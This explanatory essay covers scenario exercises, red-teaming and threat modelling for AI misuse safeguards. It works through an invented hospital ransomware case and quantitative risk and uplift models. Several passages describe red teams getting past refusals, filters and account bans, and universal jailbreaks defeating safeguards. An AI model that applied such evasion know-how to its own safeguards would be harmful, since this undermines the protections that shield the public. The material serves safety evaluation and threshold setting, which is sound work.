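# Scenario exercises for testing AI safeguards and for setting safety thresholds

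## Two uses of a scenario exercise

A scenario exercise is a way of studying a threat before it happens. The organisers write a scenario, which is a course of events with a specified actor, target, pathway and harm. They put people or AI systems into it and record what happens. Armed forces, emergency services and computer-security teams have long used this method. In AI safety it has two uses: testing whether a safeguard works, and deciding what a safeguard must achieve or when a system needs one. A safeguard is any technical or organisational measure for preventing or limiting harm from an AI system, such as a filter on a model's answers or an emergency plan.

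In a hypothetical scenario, a criminal group with some money and modest technical skill gets access to an AI model. With the model's help, the group writes convincing emails to hospital staff, breaks into one hospital's network after another, locks the patient records and demands payment to unlock them. The hospitals cancel operations, and ambulances take patients to other hospitals further away.

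In the first use, testing, the model's developer has already settled what it is defending against. It has a threat model, which is the stated set of actors, resources, pathways and harms that a safeguard has to deal with. Here, the threat is groups of about this size and skill using the public version of the model against hospitals. A responsible body, perhaps the company's board or a regulator, has also set a tolerance, which is the amount of harm or risk it has decided to accept. From the tolerance, the developer has worked out a requirement, such as how often an attacker may get useful help before the safeguard counts as inadequate. The safeguard is also in place. The model declines to help with break-ins, and a monitoring system closes accounts that keep trying. To find out whether the safeguard meets the requirement, testers play the criminals, with the criminals' budget and access,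 and count how often they get through.

A scenario exercise can also help set thresholds when there is not yet a safeguard or requirement to test. For example, a developer may not know whether a new model is good enough at breaking into networks to need protection, or what protection would suffice. It can run the hospital scenario with some teams who have the model and others who do not, and estimate the uplift, which is the increase in an actor's chance of causing harm that comes from having the AI system. After repeating the runs with weaker and stronger models, the developer can propose what protection a model needs at a given level of skill. The exercise can also be used to set a response trigger, an observable event or level that starts an agreed action, such as the number of locked hospitals at which a health ministry declares an emergency.

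| | Testing use | Threshold-setting use |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at the start | The threat model, the tolerance, the requirement and the safeguard | The scenario, and a tolerance or at least an outcome to avoid |
| Unknown | Whether the safeguard meets the requirement | What the safeguard must achieve, or the level of capability or risk at which it becomes necessary |
| What counts as a result | A pass or a fail, with a record of how the testers got through | A proposed requirement, limit or trigger, with its uncertainty |

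A tester slipping past the monitoring system may count as a failure when the exercise is used to test safeguards, but when it is used to set a threshold, the same event is a measurement, because there is no requirement yet to fail. Problems arise when an organisation runs the exercise without a requirement and decides afterwards that the result was good enough. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies have strong incentives to find a level of risk acceptable in hindsight, and that a limit stated in advance leaves them less freedom to do so.

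Many exercises on AI models leave their purpose unclear. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, reviewed six publicly reported exercises and the research literature, and found no agreement on scope, structure or criteria for success. They want organisers to answer several questions before starting, including which threat model the exercise probes and what level of risk is acceptable. Until organisers can answer both of these, they are exploring rather than testing, even if they call the exercise a test.

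### Red teams, tabletop exercises and war games

A red team is a group of people or systems assigned to act as the adversary and find where a safeguard or plan fails. In the hospital case, its members try to get the model to help with the break-in. In its glossary of security terms, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adds that a red team aims to improve an organisation's security by showing the effects of successful attacks and what works for the defenders.

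A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion, with no actual attack, in which participants take roles and decide how to respond to a scenario as it unfolds. For example, the facilitator tells the developer's head of security, a hospital manager and a police officer that three hospitals have lost their records, and each says what they would do. NIST's *tabletop exercise* entry gives the purpose as validating a plan, which is the testing use. FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*, a teaching page from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, lists more purposes, including validating plans and assessing what types of systems an organisation needs to prevent or respond to an incident. The second of these is close to the threshold-setting use. FEMA also distinguishes a basic form, in which the scenario stays constant, from an advanced one, in which the facilitator introduces new messages and the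 players' decisions affect what happens next.

In a war game, at least two opposing sides make decisions that change the course of events. The *Wargaming Handbook* (2017), from the UK Ministry of Defence's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, uses a working definition in which outcomes "affect, and are affected by" the players' decisions. Decisions also matter in an advanced tabletop exercise, so the line between the two is not sharp, but a war game adds an opponent who is trying to win. For example, when the developer closes the criminals' accounts, the people playing the criminals can buy stolen accounts, switch to another model or attack a clinic with weaker defences.

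The Centre divides analytical war games in a way that resembles the two uses. Planning games develop plans and rigorously examine them. Executive decision-making games inform a choice that leaders have yet to make. A single play of either kind may not support a general conclusion because it shows only one possible future, as Goldblum and Reddie (2023) warn in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*.

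This vocabulary is military. Prussian officers played Kriegsspiel, a tabletop simulation of battle, with blue pieces for their own army and red ones for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) dates the Prussian army's adoption of the game to 1812, while the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre places its origin in the 1820s. The Centre also describes a British game of 1905 that served both purposes. Major General J. M. Grierson spent five months playing out a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to ship the army across the Channel in seven days. In the game the crossing took 34 days, and France lost before the British could intervene. The mobilisation plan had failed the test, but the game also gave the planners an idea of what a workable plan would have to achieve, and they revised both the mobilisation and the crossing.

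During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute working for the US government, ran simulations in which red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency applied the idea to computer security by having independent evaluators act as attackers on classified systems. The practice reached AI much later. Majumdar and colleagues write that few people in AI without a military or security background knew the term "red teaming" when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and that within a year the hacker conference DEF CON had hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then.

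Majumdar and colleagues argue that red-teaming originally meant thinking critically about a whole undertaking, including its assumptions and the organisation behind it, but that in generative AI it has shrunk to a search for flaws in a single model, usually one that the company has already built. The wider sense survives in British defence. Wired-Gov's 2026 notice about the Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* describes red-teaming as challenging "plans, programmes, ideas, and assumptions". *STAR* (2024) uses a narrower definition from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, which covers probing AI systems and products for "harmful capabilities, outputs, or infrastructural threats". Several practitioners interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) also described the work on generative AI narrowly, as finding harmful content before the public does. In *Red Teaming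 LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), interviewees with a background in language processing thought of it as a kind of classification task.

Usage varies, and *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) calls the boundaries of the practice fuzzy. But the narrowing creates a practical problem for both uses of a scenario exercise. A red team that looks only at outputs can establish that the model will write a deceptive email to a nurse, but not whether a hospital would then lose its records. That depends on factors missing from a transcript of the model's answers, including the staff's habits and the state of the backups.

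### Four kinds of threshold

Developers and regulators use the word "threshold" for limits on quite different quantities. In Koessler and colleagues' account, each limit is a value set in advance, above which further safety measures become necessary. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes four kinds of threshold.

A compute threshold is a limit on the amount of calculation used to train a model. The EU AI Act, as Koessler and colleagues describe it, classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) as posing systemic risk and places extra duties on their providers. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, set a reporting threshold of 10^26. Training compute is easy to measure and developers can forecast it early, but it is a poor guide to danger. A small model tuned to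 break into networks would fall below the limit, and a very large but harmless model would exceed it. Koessler and colleagues and the Frontier Model Forum therefore recommend using compute thresholds only as a first filter, to pick out models for closer study.

A capability threshold is a level of AI capability at which stated safeguards or restrictions become necessary. In the hospital case, the threshold might be the ability to guide a person without security training from a first email to control of a hospital's network. Developers can test for that ability directly, which helps explain why capability thresholds have become the most common kind in their safety frameworks. They do not account for factors outside the model, such as how many criminals want to use it and how well hospitals defend themselves.

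A risk threshold sets a limit on harm itself, expressed as a likelihood and a severity, usually in numbers. Koessler and colleagues give an example that nearly fits the hospital case: the likelihood that cybercriminals use the system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. This kind of threshold is the closest to what people care about but the hardest to apply, because there are few past incidents to count and the estimates rest mostly on modelling and expert judgement.

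An outcome-based threshold starts with an outcome that must not happen and the threat scenarios that could lead to it. The Forum's example is the framework that Meta published in February 2025. For hospitals, the outcome could be the loss of emergency care across a whole region, and assessors would test whether the model could "uniquely enable" a scenario that leads to it. If criminals could do the same with a rival's model or ordinary hacking tools, the model does not uniquely enable the scenario, however capable it is.

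### How much harm, and at what capability

Setting a threshold involves deciding how much harm is acceptable and estimating the level of capability at which a model would cause that much harm. The first answer is a tolerance, and the second translates it into a capability level that a developer can test for.

The tolerance is a value judgement that no exercise can supply. Other industries have made the same judgement and set very different limits. US aviation rules limit failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite found acceptable likelihoods from one in a million to one in a hundred billion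 a year, depending on the industry and the country. Better data would not remove this 100,000-fold spread, because it reflects, at least in part, different views of what the benefits are worth, how much money to spend on safety and how cautious to be under uncertainty.

Koessler and colleagues translate a risk threshold into capability thresholds in three steps: define the risk threshold, map the pathways that lead from risk factors to harm, and find the capabilities at which the risk would exceed the threshold. They call the map a risk model and note that many developers call it a "threat model". In the hospital case, the map would need to show how many groups are willing to attack, how many of them can get the model, how much more often they succeed with it, and how quickly hospitals recover. These are matters of fact, though some are very hard to find out. Two regulators with the same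 tolerance could properly set different capability thresholds if hospitals in only one of their countries keep tested backups.

Whether a scenario's risk is within a safety threshold is only partly an empirical question, because the answer also depends on value choices, such as the threshold's scope and the baseline for comparison. US space regulators used to apply separate limits of 30 in a million to each of three dangers in a rocket launch, and later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. Overall strictness hardly changed, but the example shows that a limit for one scenario means little unless we know how many other scenarios share the same allowance. The choice of baseline matters because an increase in risk looks large compared with a world without AI and small compared with a world in which competitors already sell similar models. *Open Problems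 in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that developers choose different baselines, and that if the baseline moves, the total risk can climb while each step looks minor.

Ziosi and colleagues also find that developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, still mostly express acceptable risk through capability thresholds, which capture the possibility of harm better than its likelihood. Koessler and colleagues made a similar criticism two years earlier and added that a developer who ignores likelihood may set too strict a limit, since criminals may lack access to the model or hospitals may have improved their defences. Ziosi and colleagues stress that a safeguard's strength is hard to justify once the safeguard is no longer tied to a concrete harm.

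Developers can reasonably reply that they can measure capabilities far more reliably than risks, and that a company that has to stay under a numerical risk limit has a strong incentive to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues accept both points. For now, they want capability thresholds to guide most day-to-day decisions, and risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. Even if capability thresholds trigger action, someone still has to state how much risk is tolerable, because a company that releases a model has accepted some level of risk whether or not it has written the level down. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to choose that level. Translating it into capability thresholds requires knowledge from both companies and governments. Companies know what their systems can do and how customers use them, while governments have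 the intelligence on who might attack and where society is vulnerable.

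## Writing the threat model and choosing the scenarios

Organisers write the threat model first, because it determines which tests belong in the exercise and what counts as harm. A blog post from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University gives the example of a bank that hires a team to break into its own vault. If the bank is worried about burglars, it might give the team lockpicks and rope. If it is worried about a con artist who talks an employee into opening the vault, personnel files would be more useful. A failed break-in with lockpicks doesn't show whether an employee could be fooled, but the bank may still conclude that its vault is secure. The post also covers 23 red-teaming resources and reports that ready-made test suites have a fixed threat model built in, so an organisation that picks its software first may test against a threat it didn't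 choose.

### From the harm to the steps that cause it

A threat model starts with the harm and a unit for measuring it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses US dollars of economic damage when applying its method to cyberattacks. Dollars make scenarios easy to compare, but they can leave out a patient who dies because a cyberattack forced an ambulance to drive further. If deaths matter to the decision, the threat model needs a unit for them too.

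Developers of frontier AI also have to decide which harms are extreme enough for the special procedures in their safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) surveys how its member companies do this. They usually begin with preliminary research and conversations with experts. Analysts may start from a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that sets off a financial crash, and ask how AI could contribute to it, or start from what a model can do and ask how someone could misuse it. The Forum thinks good threat modelling usually combines the two. Researchers then study the most likely scenarios more closely, with forecasts, expert surveys, workshops, historical comparisons and tabletop exercises, until they can specify an outcome and a kind of adversary. One of the Forum's examples is a person of low or moderate skill making a known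 chemical weapon.

The Forum says a risk belongs in these frameworks if it has four features. The model adds to the danger beyond what existing tools such as search engines allow. The harm is severe and large, meaning serious harm to many people or tens of billions of dollars in damage. There is a credible pathway to the harm, even if an unlikely one. The harm could happen very quickly or be impossible to reverse. Attacks on single hospitals would probably be too small to qualify, though the loss of emergency care across a country might. Credibility is the hardest feature to judge because developers have little evidence about pathways that nobody has yet followed, and the Forum warns them against becoming too speculative.

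The threat model names the harm first, then lists the actors who might cause it, grouped by skill and resources. "Criminals" is too broad an entry, because testers need to know how much money and time to give the people playing them, and because the same model may help a novice a lot but an expert very little. A useful entry describes what the group can do unaided, what it can spend, which version of the model it can access and what it wants.

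The writers next set out the pathway from threat to harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) lists what a well-formed scenario contains: the threat that starts it, the conditions that must already hold, the intermediate events in causal order, the points where a barrier may stop it, and the final harm. In the hospital case, the barriers include staff training, network defences and backups. If the writers omit them, the developer's safeguard will look like the only thing protecting the patients from the criminals.

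Once the steps are written down, an analyst can estimate the chance of success at each one, but the chance that the whole chain succeeds also depends on how the steps are related. If each of five steps succeeds 60% of the time and the steps are independent, the whole chain succeeds about 8% of the time. If all five depend on the same skill, the figure could be close to 60%. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found that most current risk models assume independence, although an AI model that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at others.

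The analyst then marks where the AI could help the attacker. According to Jackson and colleagues, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) considers possible effects on the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success at each step, and the damage per success. Help matters most at a step where attackers usually fail. If a group already gets through a step 95% of the time, even perfect help can raise its success rate there by only five percentage points.

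### The baseline, with an invented example

The baseline is what the actor achieves without the AI. A developer that leaves it out cannot tell how much of the harm comes from its model. The hospital case, whose numbers are all invented, shows how to include the baseline in the calculation.

| Part of the threat model | Invented hospital example |
|---|---|
| Harm | H = $5 million for each successful attack |
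| Actors | Criminal groups with some money and modest technical skill, using the public version of the model |
| Pathway | Pick a hospital, get into its network, reach the patient records, lock them, demand payment |
| Steps where the AI could help | Getting into the network and reaching the records |
| Number of attempts | N = 200 a year |
| Baseline | 2% of attempts succeed without the AI |
| With the AI's help | 5% of attempts succeed |
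| Effect of safeguards | s = the share of attempts that obtain the AI's help despite the safeguards |

Without the AI, the groups succeed four times a year and cause $20 million of harm. If every attempt has the AI's help, they succeed ten times and cause $50 million. The difference is the harm that the AI adds:

Added harm = N × s × (0.05 − 0.02) × H

With no safeguards, s = 1, and the added harm is 200 × 1 × 0.03 × $5 million = $30 million a year. If safeguards deny help to half of the attempts, s = 0.5 and the added harm falls to $15 million a year. Testing the safeguards gives an estimate of s. Calculating a threshold means starting with a tolerable amount of added harm and solving for the largest acceptable s.

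The formula's result depends heavily on the baseline. If criminals can already use a rival company's model that gives them a 4% chance of success, the new model adds only one percentage point and $10 million a year, a third of the original figure.

The Frontier Model Forum describes the choice as between a fixed historical baseline and a marginal one, which changes with the tools already available. In mid-2025, by its account, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline to assess risk before safeguards. Microsoft counted open-weight models, which anyone can download, as part of what attackers already had, and Meta asked whether a model made "net new" outcomes possible. A fixed baseline gives a consistent measure, but it ignores changes unrelated to AI and can hold back a careful company while its competitors carry on. A marginal baseline allows the gradual rise in total risk that Ziosi and colleagues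 describe and the Forum calls "risk creep". If three successive models raise the success rate from 2% to 3%, then 4%, then 5%, each adds $10 million to yearly harm. A company that tolerates an increase of $15 million per model would approve all three, and yearly harm would rise by $30 million. The threat model can show this with one extra line, by stating both the increase from each model and the total increase.

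Measuring a baseline is harder than choosing one. Barrett and colleagues defined theirs as the risk with little or no use of AI, estimated it from threat-intelligence data and past cases, and had one expert review each baseline model. Jackson and colleagues expect such estimates to become less reliable because attackers now use AI in ways that incident records do not capture. Before long, an uplift study with recruited participants may be the only way to learn what people achieve without AI.

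### Recording the assumptions

The formula for the hospital example leaves a lot out. It keeps N at 200, though cheap help from the AI might attract new groups or let existing ones attack more often. If attempts doubled to 400 and all of them had the AI's help, the harm would be $100 million, or $80 million above the baseline instead of $30 million. The formula also assumes that a group blocked by the safeguards still attacks with a 2% chance of success, when it might give up or find another model. It assumes that groups that get past the safeguards are no more skilled than the rest, though skill probably helps with both getting past safeguards and attacking hospitals. It also assumes that hospitals do not improve their defences during the year.

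The formula is still useful, but someone has to write down its assumptions. Jackson and colleagues recommend recording the assumptions behind each number, the evidence for them and how confident the modellers are. After an event such as the release of a far more capable model or the discovery of a new kind of attack, the people who maintain the threat model can look up which numbers it affects. The workshop participants generally preferred updating after such events to updating only on fixed dates.

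### Starting from harms, actors or the structure of the system

Analysts can choose to start with the harm, which makes it easy to find several routes to one bad outcome, including routes with no attacker. Touzet and colleagues explain that in a fault tree, the analyst puts the unwanted event at the top and works backwards to the smallest combinations of failures that would cause it. This approach misses any harm that the analysts did not list.

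Starting from actors means asking what each group wants and what it would do with the model. This gives a red team a role to play, with a motive and a budget, so it suits testing for deliberate misuse. It is a poor way to find accidents, or attacks by people nobody had considered a threat.

A third approach starts from the structure of the system. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, argue that fault trees and similar methods trace harm to failures of individual parts and therefore miss hazards that arise from how parts interact. Analysts using these methods also look for a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (2025) similarly argues that a loss can occur even when every component is working properly.

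System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such cases. The analyst first lists the losses that stakeholders consider unacceptable and the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses. The analyst then diagrams who or what controls each part of the system, what commands they can give and what feedback they receive. From the diagram, the analyst identifies unsafe control actions, which are commands that would create a hazard if given, withheld or mistimed. Finally, the analyst writes scenarios that explain how each unsafe control action could come about.

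In the hospital case, one control action is closing a suspicious account. Suppose the monitoring software correctly flags the criminals' account in the evening, and an employee follows the procedure and closes it the next morning. No part of the system has failed, but the group has had all night to get the help it wanted. An analyst looking for broken parts could easily overlook this scenario, whereas STPA includes a check for actions that come too late.

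Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to a generic AI company that they reconstructed from public documents. They found a named role with the authority to widen a model's deployment but none with the authority to narrow it, though a real company may well have such a role without publishing it. They caution that the methods depend on judgement, so different analysts would draw different diagrams and find different hazards. However, the methods allow other people to inspect those judgements.

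### STPA-Sec and the Carnegie Mellon war game

In STPA-Sec, which adapts the method to security, analysts ask how an attacker could cause the unsafe control actions on purpose. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, March 2026) describes a war game at Carnegie Mellon University between a red team and a defending blue team. The blue team had to protect a base with a swarm of surveillance drones. One human operator supervised the swarm through an AI agent, and a computer-vision model detected intruders. The blue team used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and select defences.

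The red team used a modified version of the same method without full knowledge of the blue team's design. They chose the losses they wanted to cause, worked out which functions any system of this kind would have to perform, and looked for ways to make those functions go wrong.

Both teams listed the same four losses, though blue put loss of life first and red put loss of sensitive information first. They also found most of the same hazards, but blue missed one, a drone that becomes uncontrollable. Red proposed 21 attacks, 20 of them relevant to blue's system. Blue had anticipated 10 of the 21. Ten attacks succeeded at least partly. In one of these, which blue had no defence against, the drones investigated ambiguous signals, as their designers intended, and left the real threat unwatched. The teams could not settle the outcome of another attack by discussion and concluded that it needed a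 practical test.

Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec lets defenders anticipate attacks. Their war game offers only weak support for this, because no other blue team defended the same base with a different method or with none. They describe only one scenario and do not give the teams' sizes or say who judged whether an attack had worked. The teams' agreement on losses and hazards is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both followed the same procedure. The result is more informative about completeness, since the blue team went through its own system methodically and still failed to foresee more than half of its opponent's ideas. An exercise built only on the blue team's list would have left out all the ideas it missed.

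### Choosing which scenarios to run

A threat model usually contains many more scenarios than it is practical to run. Murray and colleagues narrow them down by combining actors, targets and vectors (types of attack) and selecting the most relevant combinations. They prefer scenarios that are representative of the actors and, where historical data exist, have been common in the past. Typical cases are sensible for estimating the harm in an ordinary year, but selecting for them can exclude scenarios without a precedent.

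Leaving out severe cases can distort even an average. In the invented example, suppose that one successful attack in a hundred shuts down emergency care across a region and costs $500 million, while the other 99 cost $5 million each. Including the regional case raises the average cost per success from $5 million to almost $10 million. Organisers might well drop that case as untypical, though it accounts for about half of the total harm. However, a worst case alone is a poor basis for a limit, because it doesn't show how likely that case is.

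The right balance depends partly on the purpose of the exercise. Jackson and colleagues suggest that setting or enforcing a risk threshold may require conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates, while a rough estimate may be enough to decide which safeguard to improve first. For testing safeguards, the most demanding cases in the threat model are usually the most informative, because a safeguard that withstands the best-funded group will probably withstand the others.

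The choice of scenarios can depend on the decision they have to inform. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies Murray and colleagues' method to biological weapons in order to compare three AI companies' thresholds. The target is always the civilian population, and the paper favours scenarios that match the harms in the companies' own frameworks. One scenario corresponds to a level at Anthropic and at OpenAI but has no equivalent at Google DeepMind, so it cannot be used to compare all three.

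No one has an objective test for whether a set of scenarios is large enough. Jackson and colleagues report that coverage is incomplete even in cybersecurity, which has well-established lists of attack types, and that many current methods may therefore produce lower bounds on the risk. The $30 million in the hospital example is a lower bound because it covers only one kind of group and one kind of target. A grid of actors, targets and vectors shows which combinations the organisers have skipped, so they can give a reason for each, but it contains only the categories they thought of. They can also ask people who have not seen the list to propose scenarios, and count how many are new. Many new scenarios mean that the list has gaps. Finding none is weaker evidence that the list is complete, particularly when the newcomers have the same background as the original writers.

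Scenarios need detail, because players cannot respond to "a cyberattack occurs". Yet every added detail makes a scenario less likely or leaves its likelihood unchanged. An attack on a hospital in winter, during a staff shortage, by a group with a grudge against its director, cannot be more probable than an attack on a hospital, but it may feel more probable because it is easier to picture. Touzet and colleagues describe the underlying bias, the availability heuristic, in which people judge an event's likelihood by how easily examples come to mind. An expert may therefore give too much weight to a recent, well-publicised failure. Organisers can reduce the effect by asking for estimates of the general case before anyone reads the story. They can also use the Delphi method, collecting anonymous estimates over several rounds and summarising the group's reasons after each. Barrett and colleagues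 used this method with nine cybersecurity experts for one of their scenarios.

The writers need to know both the field where the harm would occur and how AI changes work in that field. Few people know both, so a hospital scenario might need a security specialist, someone who runs a hospital and someone who has watched people use the model. Independence also matters, because a developer that writes its own scenarios can leave out the ones its safeguard would fail. Some of the workshop participants Jackson and colleagues consulted wanted developers to produce at least the basic risk models, and outside evaluators to check, challenge or extend them with their own information. The participants also warned against letting one organisation sell services to a developer and later audit it. Outsiders need enough detail to do this work, but a detailed scenario may help an attacker. The participants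 therefore favoured publishing the general findings and giving the specifics only to trusted technical bodies.

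## Testing technical safeguards against a fixed threat model

Once a developer has a threat model and a set of scenarios, it can test whether its safeguards meet the requirement. In February 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, set out a five-step process for this in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. The document covers misuse safeguards, the technical measures that stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model, but not protection against theft of the model. The developer writes the requirement in the first step and gathers evidence only in the third, which makes it harder to fit the requirement to the results.

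### The five steps

The developer begins by stating what its safeguards have to achieve. AISI suggests rewording an existing rule, perhaps from the company's safety framework or usage policy. For example, "Users are not allowed to carry out cyberattacks with the model" becomes "safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks with the model". The statement should also name the attackers and any assumptions. In September 2026, after concluding that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards must "robustly prevent malicious actors" from using the model for end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. This names a harm, but "robustly" is not something testers can measure. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from May 2025, covers which measurements of a safeguard to use and what thresholds to set on them.

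Next, the developer lists the safeguards it plans to use. AISI distinguishes between system safeguards, which stop people with access from getting harmful behaviour out of the model; access safeguards, which keep attackers off the system; and maintenance safeguards, which keep the other measures effective as new attacks appear. In the hospital case, these could be the model's refusals, identity checks on new accounts, and a team that repairs weaknesses. The developer decides what goes on the list and may withhold commercially sensitive details from some outsiders. If the list includes measures that the developer only hopes to finish before release, the testers may examine a different system from the one customers get.

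The third step is to gather evidence. A developer can have a red team attack the safeguards together or one at a time, test them with a fixed set of harmful requests, or use other AI systems to search for weaknesses. AISI wants third parties either to gather the evidence or to assess the developer's. A high refusal rate on a public list of harmful questions is poor evidence by itself, because a real attacker who is refused will rephrase the request and try again.

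A safeguard that is strong at release can weaken later, so the developer also needs to plan how often to repeat the tests and which events call for an earlier repeat. A promise to review the safeguards "regularly" is of little use without a date, a responsible person and a result that would force a change.

Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the reassessment plan are sufficient. It writes a justification that the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to. A poor justification describes how much testing took place, such as hundreds of hours of red-teaming, without connecting the results to the requirement. AISI sees value in showing the justification to third parties for criticism and publishing it, redacted if necessary, but the company that wants to release the model still makes the decision.

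### Measuring a red team's effort

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) follows these steps for an imaginary developer. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The main claim in this one is that an AI assistant with its safeguards adds no more than a threshold amount of expected harm, T. The attackers have little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt means spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer already knows from capability tests that the unprotected model would help these attackers, so it cannot argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous.

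The hypothetical developer trains the model to refuse, filters questions and answers, checks users' identities and bans suspicious accounts. It also pays people who report weaknesses and fixes the known ones every 24 hours.

To test the safeguards, experts on the threat write a representative set of harmful requests and keep it from the team that builds the safeguards. A red team then tries to get the assistant to fulfil the requests, in any wording and any order. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the unprotected model's. Each tester's results form a curve that relates the time spent evading safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled. This curve contains more information than a count of successes. If every tester eventually gets through but needs four months, a count would show only that the safeguard failed, although many real attackers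 would have given up.

Account bans are awkward to test in this way because a banned tester stops producing results. Clymer and colleagues let the testers continue, tell them when they would have been banned, and add a time penalty to their scores. The penalty is based on how long a separate red team takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust it for illegal methods that the testers cannot use. The developer then combines the testers' curves and extends the trend beyond the test period.

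The curves give a conservative estimate of the risk from real attacks only if the testers are at least as good as the attackers. Clymer and colleagues want testers with proven skill, the same resources as the novices, and at least as much information about the safeguards. The developer pays the testers a bonus for getting past the safeguards, and none of them may own shares in the company. Testers may also start with the easiest requests, whereas a real novice would need answers in an order that suits the attack. These conditions should make the estimated risk too high rather than too low.

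### From effort to expected harm

Clymer and colleagues then use an uplift model, which is a set of equations that turns the testers' time into expected harm. Experts estimate the number of attempts a year, a, and the average damage from a successful attempt, D. They also estimate how long novices keep trying and how their chance of success grows with the time they spend. For any given situation, the yearly risk is:

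R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, p(t) is the chance that an attempt lasting time t succeeds, and f(t) describes how the novices' attempts are distributed over different lengths of time. The integral is the average chance of success across the novices who give up early and those who persist. As in the hospital example, the added risk, U, is the difference from the baseline without the assistant:

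U = R(safeguarded assistant) − R(no assistant)

The red team's results enter through p(t). If a novice with the unprotected model makes Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days. The safeguards add E(r) days, which is the time that the red team needed to get r requests fulfilled. Clymer and colleagues assume that the novice ends up with the same chance of success, only later:

p(safeguarded, at r/Q + E(r)) = p(unprotected, at r/Q)

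For example, suppose a novice makes three requests a day to the unprotected model and has a 4% chance of success after 60 requests, or 20 days. If the red team needed 100 days to get 60 requests past the safeguards, a novice using the safeguarded model reaches 4% on day 120. A novice who gives up after two months never reaches it. The estimate of added risk therefore depends heavily on how long novices keep trying, which a red team does not measure.

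The uplift model makes six assumptions: (1) novices cannot succeed in less than two weeks; (2) the number of attempts is fixed and they are spread evenly over the year; (3) attempts are independent; (4) the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes; (5) novices make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards; and (6) novices make a fixed number of requests a day and would gain little from making more. Clymer and colleagues say that some of these assumptions are false, but that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk.

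This is easier for some assumptions than for others. A developer can choose a generous number of requests a day, but nobody knows how many new attackers a helpful assistant would attract. An assistant might also make a successful attack more destructive, so its effects would not be limited to time. The independence assumption is probably the weakest, because one attacker's discovery can help all the others.

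Much of the evidence in the safety case is also expert judgement, including the judgement that the assumptions are conservative. Clymer and colleagues call their equations a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and they warn that too much caution would burden companies with false alarms. They still think an uncertain model is generally better than none. That seems right for finding which number matters most, but a decision to release an AI model should not depend on small differences in U.

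### The one-month rule

The developer in the safety case uses three policies to act on its risk estimate. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below T. After release, the red team keeps working, sometimes spending months on one line of attack, and may look for or buy weaknesses that others have found. If the developer forecasts that the risk will exceed T, it has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

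The month is arbitrary, so Clymer and colleagues check it with a simulation. Novices begin their attempts at random times, and at some point a universal jailbreak appears, which is a way past the safeguards that works for any request. From then on, the assistant behaves as though it had no safeguards. With the example parameters, three months pass before the yearly rate of risk rises above T, which leaves time to act. The delay occurs because attempts take a long time, and even novices who are halfway through need time to use the extra help. The simulation assumes that news of the jailbreak does not attract new attackers.

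The rule works poorly for harms that happen quickly. A criminal group might need only a few days of the model's help to attack a hospital. In the hospital formula, if the safeguards fail completely, the added harm rises immediately to $30 million a year, or $2.5 million a month. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is difficult to make when a small number of requests can cause serious harm, and they leave open the question of fast-moving threats.

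### A pass mark for the hospital safeguard

The hospital formula treats safeguards more simply than the uplift model does. It assumes that each attempt either gets the AI's help or does not, and s is the share of attempts that do. Suppose the responsible body tolerates at most $3 million of added harm a year. The added harm without safeguards is $30 million a year, so s can be at most 3/30, or 10%.

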